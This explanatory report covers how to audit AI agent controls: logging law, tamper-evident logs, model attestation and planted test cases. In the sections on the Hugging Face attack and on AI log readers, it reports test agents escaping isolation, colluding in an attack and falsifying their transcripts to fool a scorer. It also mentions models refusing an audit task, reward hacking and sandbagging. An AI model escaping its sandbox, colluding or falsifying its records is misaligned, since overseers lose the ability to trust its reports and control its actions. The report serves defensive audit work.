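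The customer whose order history was emailed to a stranger needs a record of that email, which the control allowed. If the record shows a score of 0.91, above the blocking threshold, the pipeline failed to enforce the threshold. If it shows 0.40, the pipeline followed the rule but the scorer underestimated the risk. If there is no record, the email may have bypassed the scorer. These faults need different repairs, but none of them leaves an entry in a log that records only blocked actions, so an auditor could not tell them apart. Nian and colleagues therefore want the enforcement step to record every action it allows or blocks.

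Storage is a weak reason to leave passes out of the log. If each of the retailer's million daily requests produced ten two-kilobyte records, six months of records would take up about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The harm to customers' privacy is a more serious objection.

### What a scan of six projects shows

Nian and colleagues argue that agent software is generally far from auditable. Part of their evidence is an archived scan of six prominent open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan used Agent Audit, a tool that analyses code without running it, and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them classed as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without validating it, which can let an attacker run commands or extract data.

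Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are about security, but argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands may be able to alter a log. However, the projects could fix all 617 problems and still keep no record of approvals, or fix none and keep excellent records. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and some of the projects, such as the benchmark MLAgentBench, are research software, not products.

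A more relevant scan would look for tools that run without writing a log entry and for sensitive actions with no place to attach an approval. Nian and colleagues propose running such checks before deployment. Their comparison of 11 earlier works addresses the question more directly. They found that none covered all five dimensions, but this finding depends on their own reading of what each work specifies and gives little information about what companies have built privately.

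### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act contains three logging duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems are mainly those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A customer-service agent that answers questions about orders is probably not high-risk, so these duties may not apply to the retailer. They might apply if the retailer let the agent decide which customers get credit.

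- *Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime.
- *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months.
- *Article 26*, also from the European Commission, places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

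None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of the three articles.

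A high-risk system that a company puts on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until the company significantly changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For products, the Commission can also limit certain requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

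The law leaves most of the record's content open. Article 12 requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. These systems' logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The record of who verified the result is much like the retailer's approval field, and Article 12 requires it for no other kind of system.

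A credit-scoring company could argue that it complies with Article 12 by logging errors and changes in accuracy, without recording who approved a refusal. The article does not mention thresholds or the rule behind a decision, and it does not specify whether to log checks that pass. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs under each company's control. If a supplier runs the scorer and its customer runs the review, one company may hold the scores and the other the approvals. Either can delete its logs after six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires keeping them longer.

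### Two draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 is the international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. By June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comments from national standards bodies. CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish prEN 18229-1 in May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

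An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, defines auditability as the capability to collect and make available the evidence an audit needs. It says that a log entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level. An entry could have all five and still not record an approval. The draft tells companies to choose which events to log according to risk, and to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, where an auditor can examine them. A retailer that logs only what its controls block, for example, would have to defend that choice in writing. But the draft's introduction warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a problem because nobody can add a missing field to old entries.

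The draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has two provisions that would help the retailer's auditor. It defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, which would cover an approval that never came. The draft also ties log retention to the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, a company must keep its logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. The disclosure of a home address is irreversible, and the victim might not learn of it for a year, so keeping logs for six months would not be enough.

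However, the draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to verify that a system matches the version on the market and stays within its intended purpose. The expected verifiers are public authorities and the provider. A log could meet that definition without letting a customer's auditor check whether the deployer followed its own threshold. The retailer would have to design its log for that check itself, by working out which fields its rules require.

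### Privacy and retention

A full log gathers in one place the data that the controls exist to protect. The record above links to a home address, a list of orders and a draft that nobody should have received, so a thief who copied the log and its linked files would have all of these without needing to trick the agent. Most entries would concern customers who did nothing unusual. Reviewers also have reason to object, because the log shows their decisions minute by minute.

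Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how companies collect, keep and redact evidence, rather than as a sixth dimension of auditability. Privacy still conflicts with auditability, because their proposition also applies to redaction. If the retailer deletes a required field to protect a customer, the rule becomes undecidable, just as if the field had never existed.

Many rules can be checked without the sensitive value. To check the rule about approval, an auditor needs to know that the email contained a home address, but not what the address was. To check that data went only to an address on file, the auditor needs only the result of comparing the two addresses. The retailer can therefore keep categories and results in its main log and leave out the values. This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a town combined with a few order dates might be enough to identify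 the father. In the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN addresses such indirect identification by defining de-identification to include altering data so that nobody can identify a person even indirectly.

If the log leaves out the values, the auditor also has to trust the retailer's own comparison and can't judge whether 0.86 was a sensible score. Tiered access is a reasonable solution. The auditor could see the decision fields for every email but open the drafts and customer records only for a random sample or a complaint, and the log would record each opening. The log could identify reviewers by number, with their names in a separate file.

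The retailer can also keep different parts of the record for different periods, such as six months for the drafts and three years for the decision fields. Because the drafts are in a separate store, it can delete them and keep the decisions. When it receives a complaint, it should suspend deletion of all related records. However, if a customer complains after seven months, the log may contain a score of 0.40 but no draft to explain it, although a copy of a sent email may survive in the retailer's mail system or the recipient's inbox.

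EU law allows such compromises. The Digital Omnibus states that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, and the six-month minimum does not apply where that law provides otherwise. But a dishonest operator could also use this flexibility as an excuse to remove the recipient's address from an embarrassing record. The retailer should therefore write down in advance what it will redact and have software redact every record the same way. Its auditor can then compare the redacted fields with the list of rules to see which rules can still be checked.

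## Whether the log is true, complete and readable

The fifth premise is that the log is true, complete and readable. An auditor who finds "Reviewer 7" in the approval field still has to decide whether that entry is true. The three properties can fail separately. The retailer could keep a true record of every email except the one that leaked, or a record so long that nobody can find the leak.

### Four levels of protection

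Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | What it does |
|---|---|
| None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace |
| Append-only | The system does not let anyone delete or reorder entries |
| Hash-chained | A mathematical link joins each entry to the one before, so a change breaks the later links |
| Signed | The operator also signs entries or batches with a secret key, and outsiders can verify the signatures without the operator's system |

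Only two of the earlier approaches surveyed had hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Added delay is a weak reason to leave it out, because the Aegis firewall keeps signed, hash-chained records and delays a typical tool call by less than ten milliseconds.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry covers the entry and the previous code:

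*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose these four entries concern the email that sent a customer's order history to a stranger. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, scorer 3.2 gives the draft 0.91 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:10, threshold 0.80, decision: hold | b940 |
| 3 | 14:02:11, email sent, approved by: none | 2fd8 |
| 4 | 14:02:12, session closed | e6a3 |

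An employee changes "none" in entry 3 to "Reviewer 7" to hide the breach. The hash of entry 3 is now 91c7, which doesn't match the stored 2fd8. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, entry 4's hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from 2fd8. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

But the employee can also recalculate the hash of entry 4, which takes a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again, and nothing in the log shows that it had a different ending. Deleting entries 3 and 4 would be even easier. The remaining two form a valid chain that ends with a decision to hold the email.

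Signatures stop an employee who lacks the key from rewriting entries, but not from deleting entries from the end of the log, since the remaining signatures stay valid. They also don't stop the retailer, which holds the key, from doing either. A signature proves only that the retailer signed an entry, so it can't reassure an outsider who thinks the retailer might lie.

### A copy of the latest hash held outside

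The retailer can solve much of this problem by regularly sending the latest hash to someone it does not control. If the auditor received e6a3 that afternoon, the four entries will match that hash later only if they are unchanged.

| Change to the log | Signed hash chain alone | With a recent hash held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits, removes or reorders earlier entries | Detected | Detected |
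| Someone cuts off the last entries | Missed | Detected back to the last hash sent out |
| The holder of the key rewrites the log | Missed | Detected back to the last hash sent out |
| The operator shows two auditors different versions | Missed | Detected if both check the same outside hash |
| The system never writes an entry | Missed | Missed |
| An entry is false when the system writes it | Missed | Missed |

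*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested several of these cases by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated agent events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last, where no later entry could reveal the change. It also missed every fork, a second, internally consistent version of the log. The system caught all ten forks once it regularly posted hashes to a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers.

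At the fees they assumed, covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain. The retailer's million daily requests produce about ten million entries, so with batches of 10,000 it would publish a hash roughly every 86 seconds and pay about $2.30 a day. It may not need a blockchain, because Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a public log can be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on one beforehand. Sending the hash to the auditor would also work. The hash does need to be kept somewhere the retailer doesn't control, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders still have to trust the operator if it controls the append-only log.

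The interval between hashes determines how much of the recent log an operator could still rewrite. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes such a log for robots, suggests sending a hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings and after each mission in a low-risk simulator. An operator can delay a hash to gain time for rewriting, so someone has to check for late hashes.

This arrangement still lets the retailer delete drafts before decisions, as it plans to. Its chain can contain a hash of each draft instead of the text, so that deleting a draft leaves the chain intact. The auditor can't recover a deleted draft from its hash, but if the customer later produces the email from his inbox, the auditor can use the hash to check that the text is the same.

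The faults in the last two rows of the table are harder to fix. If the software had never written entry 3, entry 4 would have followed entry 2 with a valid hash. If it had written "Reviewer 7" when nobody had reviewed the email, the chain would have preserved the false entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals and warn that nobody can trust new entries after an attacker takes over the machine. An auditor needs a second source of evidence to find these faults.

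### Which scorer ran

Entry 1 lists version 3.2 of the scorer, but the version number doesn't prove which model ran. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's family of open models, gave outputs statistically incompatible with Meta's published weights. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) notes that the model behind a name may change from one day to the next. Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, wants the name of every deployed version to include a published hash.

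The retailer could hash the scorer's weights at startup and put the result in each decision record, along with hashes of the email and any instructions to the scorer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links a model, its inputs and its output in this way. The auditor would then know which weights file to ask for. But if the retailer's ordinary software wrote the hash, that software could record the hash of one file while running another.

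Hardware can make this substitution much harder. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for an outsider who receives the report.

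1. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer.
2. The hash must match an approved version of the software.
3. The report must contain a fresh random number that the outsider supplied, which rules out an old report.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to a runtime control. The guardrail runs in the protected region, and any user can verify that it ran while the agent was producing a response. This is close to what the retailer's auditor needs. However, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is any good. A scorer that gave every email 0.10 would pass all three checks. The hash therefore has to be traceable to source code that someone has audited and can rebuild into the identical program.

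Some suppliers will refuse to show an auditor their scorer. They can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular set of weights produced an output, without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes such proofs for language models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that uses only the text a service returns and needs no help from the provider. This test suits a chatbot's customers better than the retailer's customers, who never see the scores.

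The retailer's simplest option is to give its auditor a copy of each scorer version, so the auditor can rerun a sample of emails and compare the results with the log. Even a perfect match would not prove that the scorer ran before the emails went out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes this point about checks that compare a model's internal activity with a replay, because a dishonest provider could write any text and calculate matching activity afterwards. The retailer could likewise send its emails unscored and fill in the correct scores overnight. Requiring it to send out a hash every 86 seconds would limit the time it has to fill in the scores to 86 seconds.

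### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An honest retailer may fail this test too, because scorer 3.2 may not give the email about the father's account exactly 0.86 a second time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Willison (2025) reports an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that answers vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with how busy it is. An email scored in the Christmas rush could therefore get a slightly different score during an audit in February.

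For most emails, a small difference between the logged and rerun scores hardly matters, and a rerun at 0.8598 supports a logged 0.86. The auditor should fix a tolerance in advance and separately review scores within that tolerance of 0.80. The problem is worse for scorers that write out their reasoning before a verdict, because one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

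Operators can remove the variation. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that SGLang, a program for running language models, has adopted calculations that give identical results regardless of the number of requests. Auditors can also allow for the variation. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model's output on a trusted copy of the model and measures how far the two diverge. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original. A scorer that returns one number per email gives an auditor much less to compare, so the retailer's auditor would need to rerun many emails.

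### A hard case: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The company meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. Although the agents were being tested rather than serving customers, investigators faced the same questions about records that the retailer's auditor would.

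The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information.

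Their two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were individual messages.

The transcripts and the board were separate records of the same events, so the investigators could use the board to measure gaps in the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They found it for 93. For another six they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, both figures could be off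 by several percentage points.

This test had already changed the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues sampled 15 messages about the attack and could match only three to transcripts in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Without the test, the investigators could have assumed that the first set covered nearly all of the relevant activity.

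The retailer's auditor could do the same with the mail server by drawing 100 sent emails and looking for their decision records. Even if all 100 had records, up to about 3% of sent emails could plausibly lack one. That would be 18,000 emails a day, so the auditor would want a much larger sample.

Comparing two records cannot reveal events missing from both. Some agents also exchanged messages outside the board, although the investigators believe these were a small minority of the traffic. The board itself was also vulnerable, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board. A daily hash of the board, stored outside that system, would have let them check.

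### Missing times, missing endings and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times within its time and computing limits. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had received the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any.

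That accuracy was good enough for a timeline of an attack that lasted days, but would not be for the retailer's rule on approvals, where a review and the email that depends on it may be seconds apart. Recording the time of each action takes almost no effort, and later work cannot fully make up for a missing record.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some of it disappeared when the agents' computing environments were reset, and an unknown share of the transcripts seem to stop early. In three of the traced cases, the transcript of the agent that probably wrote the message ended between half an hour and about three and a half hours before the message appeared on the board. An auditor with only the transcript might have mistaken its last line for the agent's last action.

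Most seriously, at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the false records they found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough falsification might leave nothing to find. Their first search for deception found no false records. A later search designed to find them missed some cases the investigators already knew about, so they expect the true share to be higher than 7%.

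A hash chain would not have exposed these records, because they were false from the start. A second record helps if it comes from a system the agent cannot change. The mail server's list of sent messages could be that record for the retailer, if the agent can only send mail through the server. The auditor should ask which parts of the logging system run on machines the agent can change. Companies usually protect a log against outside intruders and dishonest staff, but here the threat was the system whose actions the log recorded.

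### What can be recovered without a log

Sometimes an auditor has only the text that agents produced, perhaps because someone copied it from one company's system into another's. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of such text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, which hides a statistical signal in what it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

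Ordinary watermarks adapted to the task attributed almost as many tokens correctly (74% to 84%, compared with 82% to 87%), so much of the benefit comes from having any hidden signal. GPT-5 mini, guessing from the text alone, attributed 19% to 32% correctly. The signal had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in two mathematics tests.

Finding out which agent caused a failure is harder. With complete transcripts, the three procedures tested named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. After the experimenters removed the agents' names, the procedures kept only 45% to 65% of that accuracy, even with the hidden signal. With the signal, they found the exact step that went wrong in only 4% to 15% of cases.

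These results are better than no evidence, but they would rarely be enough to assign blame. The method must also be set up in advance, because every agent has to use its key while it writes. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the experiments did not include attempts to remove or forge it. Nian and colleagues say that recovery cannot check policies or repair tampered records and is no substitute for good logging. The retailer probably has only one agent writing its emails, so identifying the author would add almost nothing.

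### Who reads a log this long

No human team could have read the Hugging Face records in six days. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these often directed trees of other agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them the roughly $400,000 in API credits they used. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators could check only part of that too.

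The investigators found errors in what they did check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

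The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived them. The model available for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents had cooperated with the others in activity they knew to be unwanted. The investigators worried that reading about this collusion might encourage the analysis agents to join in. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, though models from different companies can still share blind spots.

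Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well several models read agent logs by comparing the models' verdicts on transcripts with labels METR's staff had already made by hand. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task with the original instructions.

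Hall and Thompson conclude that such readers are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Even the estimate is reliable only when the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose the retailer used a reader that caught 80% of harmful requests, and the retailer believed the false alarm rate was 5%. Only 100 of its million daily requests are harmful, so nearly all of the roughly 50,000 flags would be false. If the false alarm rate were really 5.1%, the retailer would estimate about 1,400 harmful requests a day instead of 100. The same error would hardly have mattered on the Hugging Face transcripts, where more than half of the agents had joined the attack.

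A well-designed log leaves much less for AI to read. Bindschaedler and colleagues hid failures in simulated logs and compared two ways of finding them. A text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of a dedicated field returned just the relevant entry. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of their design, but the principle is sound. The retailer's auditor can use a database query to find every email with a score of 0.80 or more and no approval. The query gives the same answer each time and can't adopt a viewpoint, as an AI reader might. Someone still has to read the drafts and the reviewers' written reasons, and a person can check a sample.

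## How an auditor tests whether the controls work

Suppose an auditor searches six months of the retailer's log and finds that the pipeline held every email that scored 0.80 or more. Contrary to the sixth premise, following the rules doesn't show that the controls work, because the auditor would find the same result if the scorer had given most harmful emails a 0.40.

### Design, operation and effect

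A control is well designed if it would address the risk when people and software follow it. It operated as designed if they followed it throughout a given period. It had an effect if there was less harm than there would have been without it. An auditor needs different evidence for each finding.

Accountants already distinguish between how a control is designed and how it operates. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to give an opinion on the controls of a company that handles other companies' data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

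| Finding | Evidence at the retailer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Design (Type 1) | The written rule, the threshold's file and the position of the check on 1 January | Whether anyone followed the rule |
| Operation (Type 2) | 60 held emails from January to June, each with a review and a written reason | Whether the pipeline held the harmful emails |
| Effect | Harmful test requests, sent with the controls on and off | Whether real attackers behave like the test |

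The retailer could pass the first two and fail the third, for example if its scorer misses half of the requests in which someone pretends to be a customer's relative. The rule would still be sensible, the check would be in the right place, and all 60 held emails would have a proper review. But the missed emails would not be among those 60, because they never reached a reviewer.

An accountant could fairly object that "operated effectively" means more than "ran", because auditors preparing a Type 2 report test controls against the company's commitments. The 60 reviews are good evidence that the retailer meets a commitment to review every email that scores 0.80 or more, but weak evidence that it meets a commitment to keep customers' data from strangers. How much the auditor has to test therefore depends on the wording of the claim.

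Certifiers acknowledge this limit. UL, a testing company, certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) exclude any safety certification of products or outputs from the management system. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, also warns in its *Response to Consultation* that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

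To measure the controls' effect, the auditor has to run the same attacks with them on and off, as Trajectory Labs did. Suppose 300 harmful test requests reach the retailer's agent in a copy of the system without the scorer and reviewers. The agent refuses 200 of them and leaks data in the other 100. With the controls on, it leaks data in 10. The retailer could truthfully say that its system stopped 97% of the attacks, but that figure includes the 200 requests the agent refused on its own. The controls prevented 90 of the 100 leaks that would have happened without them.

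### Claims, scope and routes

The auditor begins by turning the retailer's statements into claims that a test could contradict. "Our assistant protects your privacy" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, from January to June, the pipeline scored every email with personal data before sending it, held those at or above the threshold, and stopped at least 90% of attempts to get another customer's data. The auditor should also agree on the pass mark before seeing any results, because otherwise a result of 84% may seem acceptable.

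The scope lists the versions, tools, customers and dates that the claims cover. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company has properly controlled the system it built around it. A narrow scope can also mislead people who read only the verdict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a favourable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells such assessments, but the warning applies equally to them.

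Next, the auditor lists every route into and out of the system. Requests may arrive by chat, by email, in an attachment or from another company's agent. Data may leave in an email, a chat reply, an exported file or a call to an outside service. The auditor can start from the retailer's diagram but should compare it with the network's traffic records and with the list of accounts and passwords that the agent can use. If the agent still has a working password for a forgotten file-sharing service, data can leave through that service even if the diagram omits it.

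A high overall coverage figure can hide a gap in monitoring for one type of activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such tests. An auditor should therefore ask for coverage by type of activity, starting with the types that could do the most damage.

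### Tracing cases and recomputing decisions

Before running any large test, the auditor follows a few cases from beginning to end, which accountants call a walkthrough. At the retailer, these might be a held email, a released one, an exception that a reviewer approved and a request that arrived while the scorer was down. For each, the auditor compares the decision record with the records in the review tool and mail server, and asks the people involved to show what they did. The walkthrough tests whether the auditor has understood the pipeline and often reveals a step that nobody had mentioned, but it covers too few cases to show how often the pipeline fails.

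The auditor can then use software to recompute the decision for every email, which comes to about 109 million emails over six months at 600,000 a day. For each email, the software applies the threshold in force at the time to the logged score and compares the result with the actual outcome.

| Logged score | Rule requires | Logged outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Hold | Held, then rejected | The pipeline followed the rule |
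| 0.91 | Hold | Sent without approval | Enforcement failed |
| 0.40 | Release | Sent | The pipeline followed the rule, whatever the email said |
| 0.40 | Release | Held | Some other rule, perhaps an unwritten one, applied |
| None | No answer | Sent | The scorer did not run |

The last row matters because, in the arithmetic that most computers use, comparing "not a number" with 0.80 gives "false". Software that holds an email only if its score is at least 0.80 will therefore release an email whose score is "not a number", without reporting an error. A search for scores above the threshold would not find that email either.

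Recomputing decisions doesn't check whether the scores were right, so the auditor also has to read some of the emails. The sample should include released emails, because all of the scorer's misses are among them.

Those misses are hard to find by chance. In the invented figures for the retailer's scorer, 10 of the roughly 990,000 requests that pass each day are harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none. The auditor can do better by sampling just below the threshold. In the same figures, about 20,000 requests a day score between 0.60 and 0.80, and seven of them are harmful, so a random sample of 3,000 from that range would contain about one harmful request on average.

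The other three misses scored below 0.60. They may be the most informative because the scorer was wrong about them with high confidence, so part of the sample should still come from the lowest scores and from customers' complaints. A more thorough alternative is to search every transcript. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search on that scale for models that had reached the open internet. If each of the four had left one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

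### Planted test cases

Because some harms are rare, the auditor can send planted test cases, which are constructed harmful examples, through the pipeline to see whether the controls catch them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes confirming that a developer's own assessment was sound from testing the developer's claims by independent methods. Recomputing the retailer's decisions is mostly confirmation, while planting cases is an independent test. Some governments already expect similar tests. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, agencies must test an AI system's safety measures with harmful inputs and deliberately introduced faults, while attacks by a dedicated red team are only recommended.

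At the retailer, the auditor could have a few hundred fictitious customers added to the live system, then send requests for their data from addresses the auditor controls. If the pipeline fails to block one, no real person's data leaks. The requests should enter by the same routes as ordinary ones, at different hours over several weeks, and the reviewers should not know which requests are tests. One senior employee needs the full list, so that a planted attack does not set off a real emergency. Each harmful request should be paired with a similar harmless one, such as a request from the account holder's own address, because a pipeline that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

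A test copy is safer for cases that could do damage, but it may have different settings or no queue. A scorer that works well on a quiet test machine could time out during the Christmas rush, and a pipeline that fails open would then release the email without a score.

The number of cases limits what the auditor can conclude. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

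*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a control misses none of 300 test cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 0.99%, because a higher rate would produce at least one miss in such a test more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

| Planted cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 6.0% |
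| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The Aegis firewall blocked every attack in a test of the size shown in the first row, but it could still miss about one attack in 17. The retailer claims only a 90% catch rate, which is easier to test. If the pipeline catches 270 of 300 planted cases, the true rate for such cases is probably between 86% and 93%.

These limits apply only to cases like those planted. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one test than to 300. If the auditor instead plants 50 cases each of six kinds and the pipeline catches them all, the limit for the whole mix is still 1%, but the limit for any single kind is 5.8%. A retailer that worries most about impersonated relatives needs more cases of that kind.

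A fixed set of test cases also can't show how well a control catches attackers who adapt. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of model training reliably detected about 90% of known cases in which a model cheated to get a better score. When Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected cases, about 40% fell below the severity threshold, though Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. The retailer's fraudsters can't see the scorer's reasoning, but they can try again after a refusal, so a test without second attempts would overstate the catch rate.

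### Testing human review

Even when a scorer flags every planted email, the retailer can still leak data if reviewers release what it flags. The auditor should therefore put some planted emails directly into the review queue and record the share that reviewers reject, the time they take and the reasons they write. Harmful emails should stay as rare as on an ordinary day, because reviewers will read more carefully than usual if half of their emails are harmful.

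Small samples are a problem here too. If reviewers reject 45 of 50 planted emails, their true rejection rate could be between 79% and 96%, so the auditor can't tell whether the team is good or mediocre. The auditor should also repeat the test in the last week of November, when the queue reaches 12 hours.

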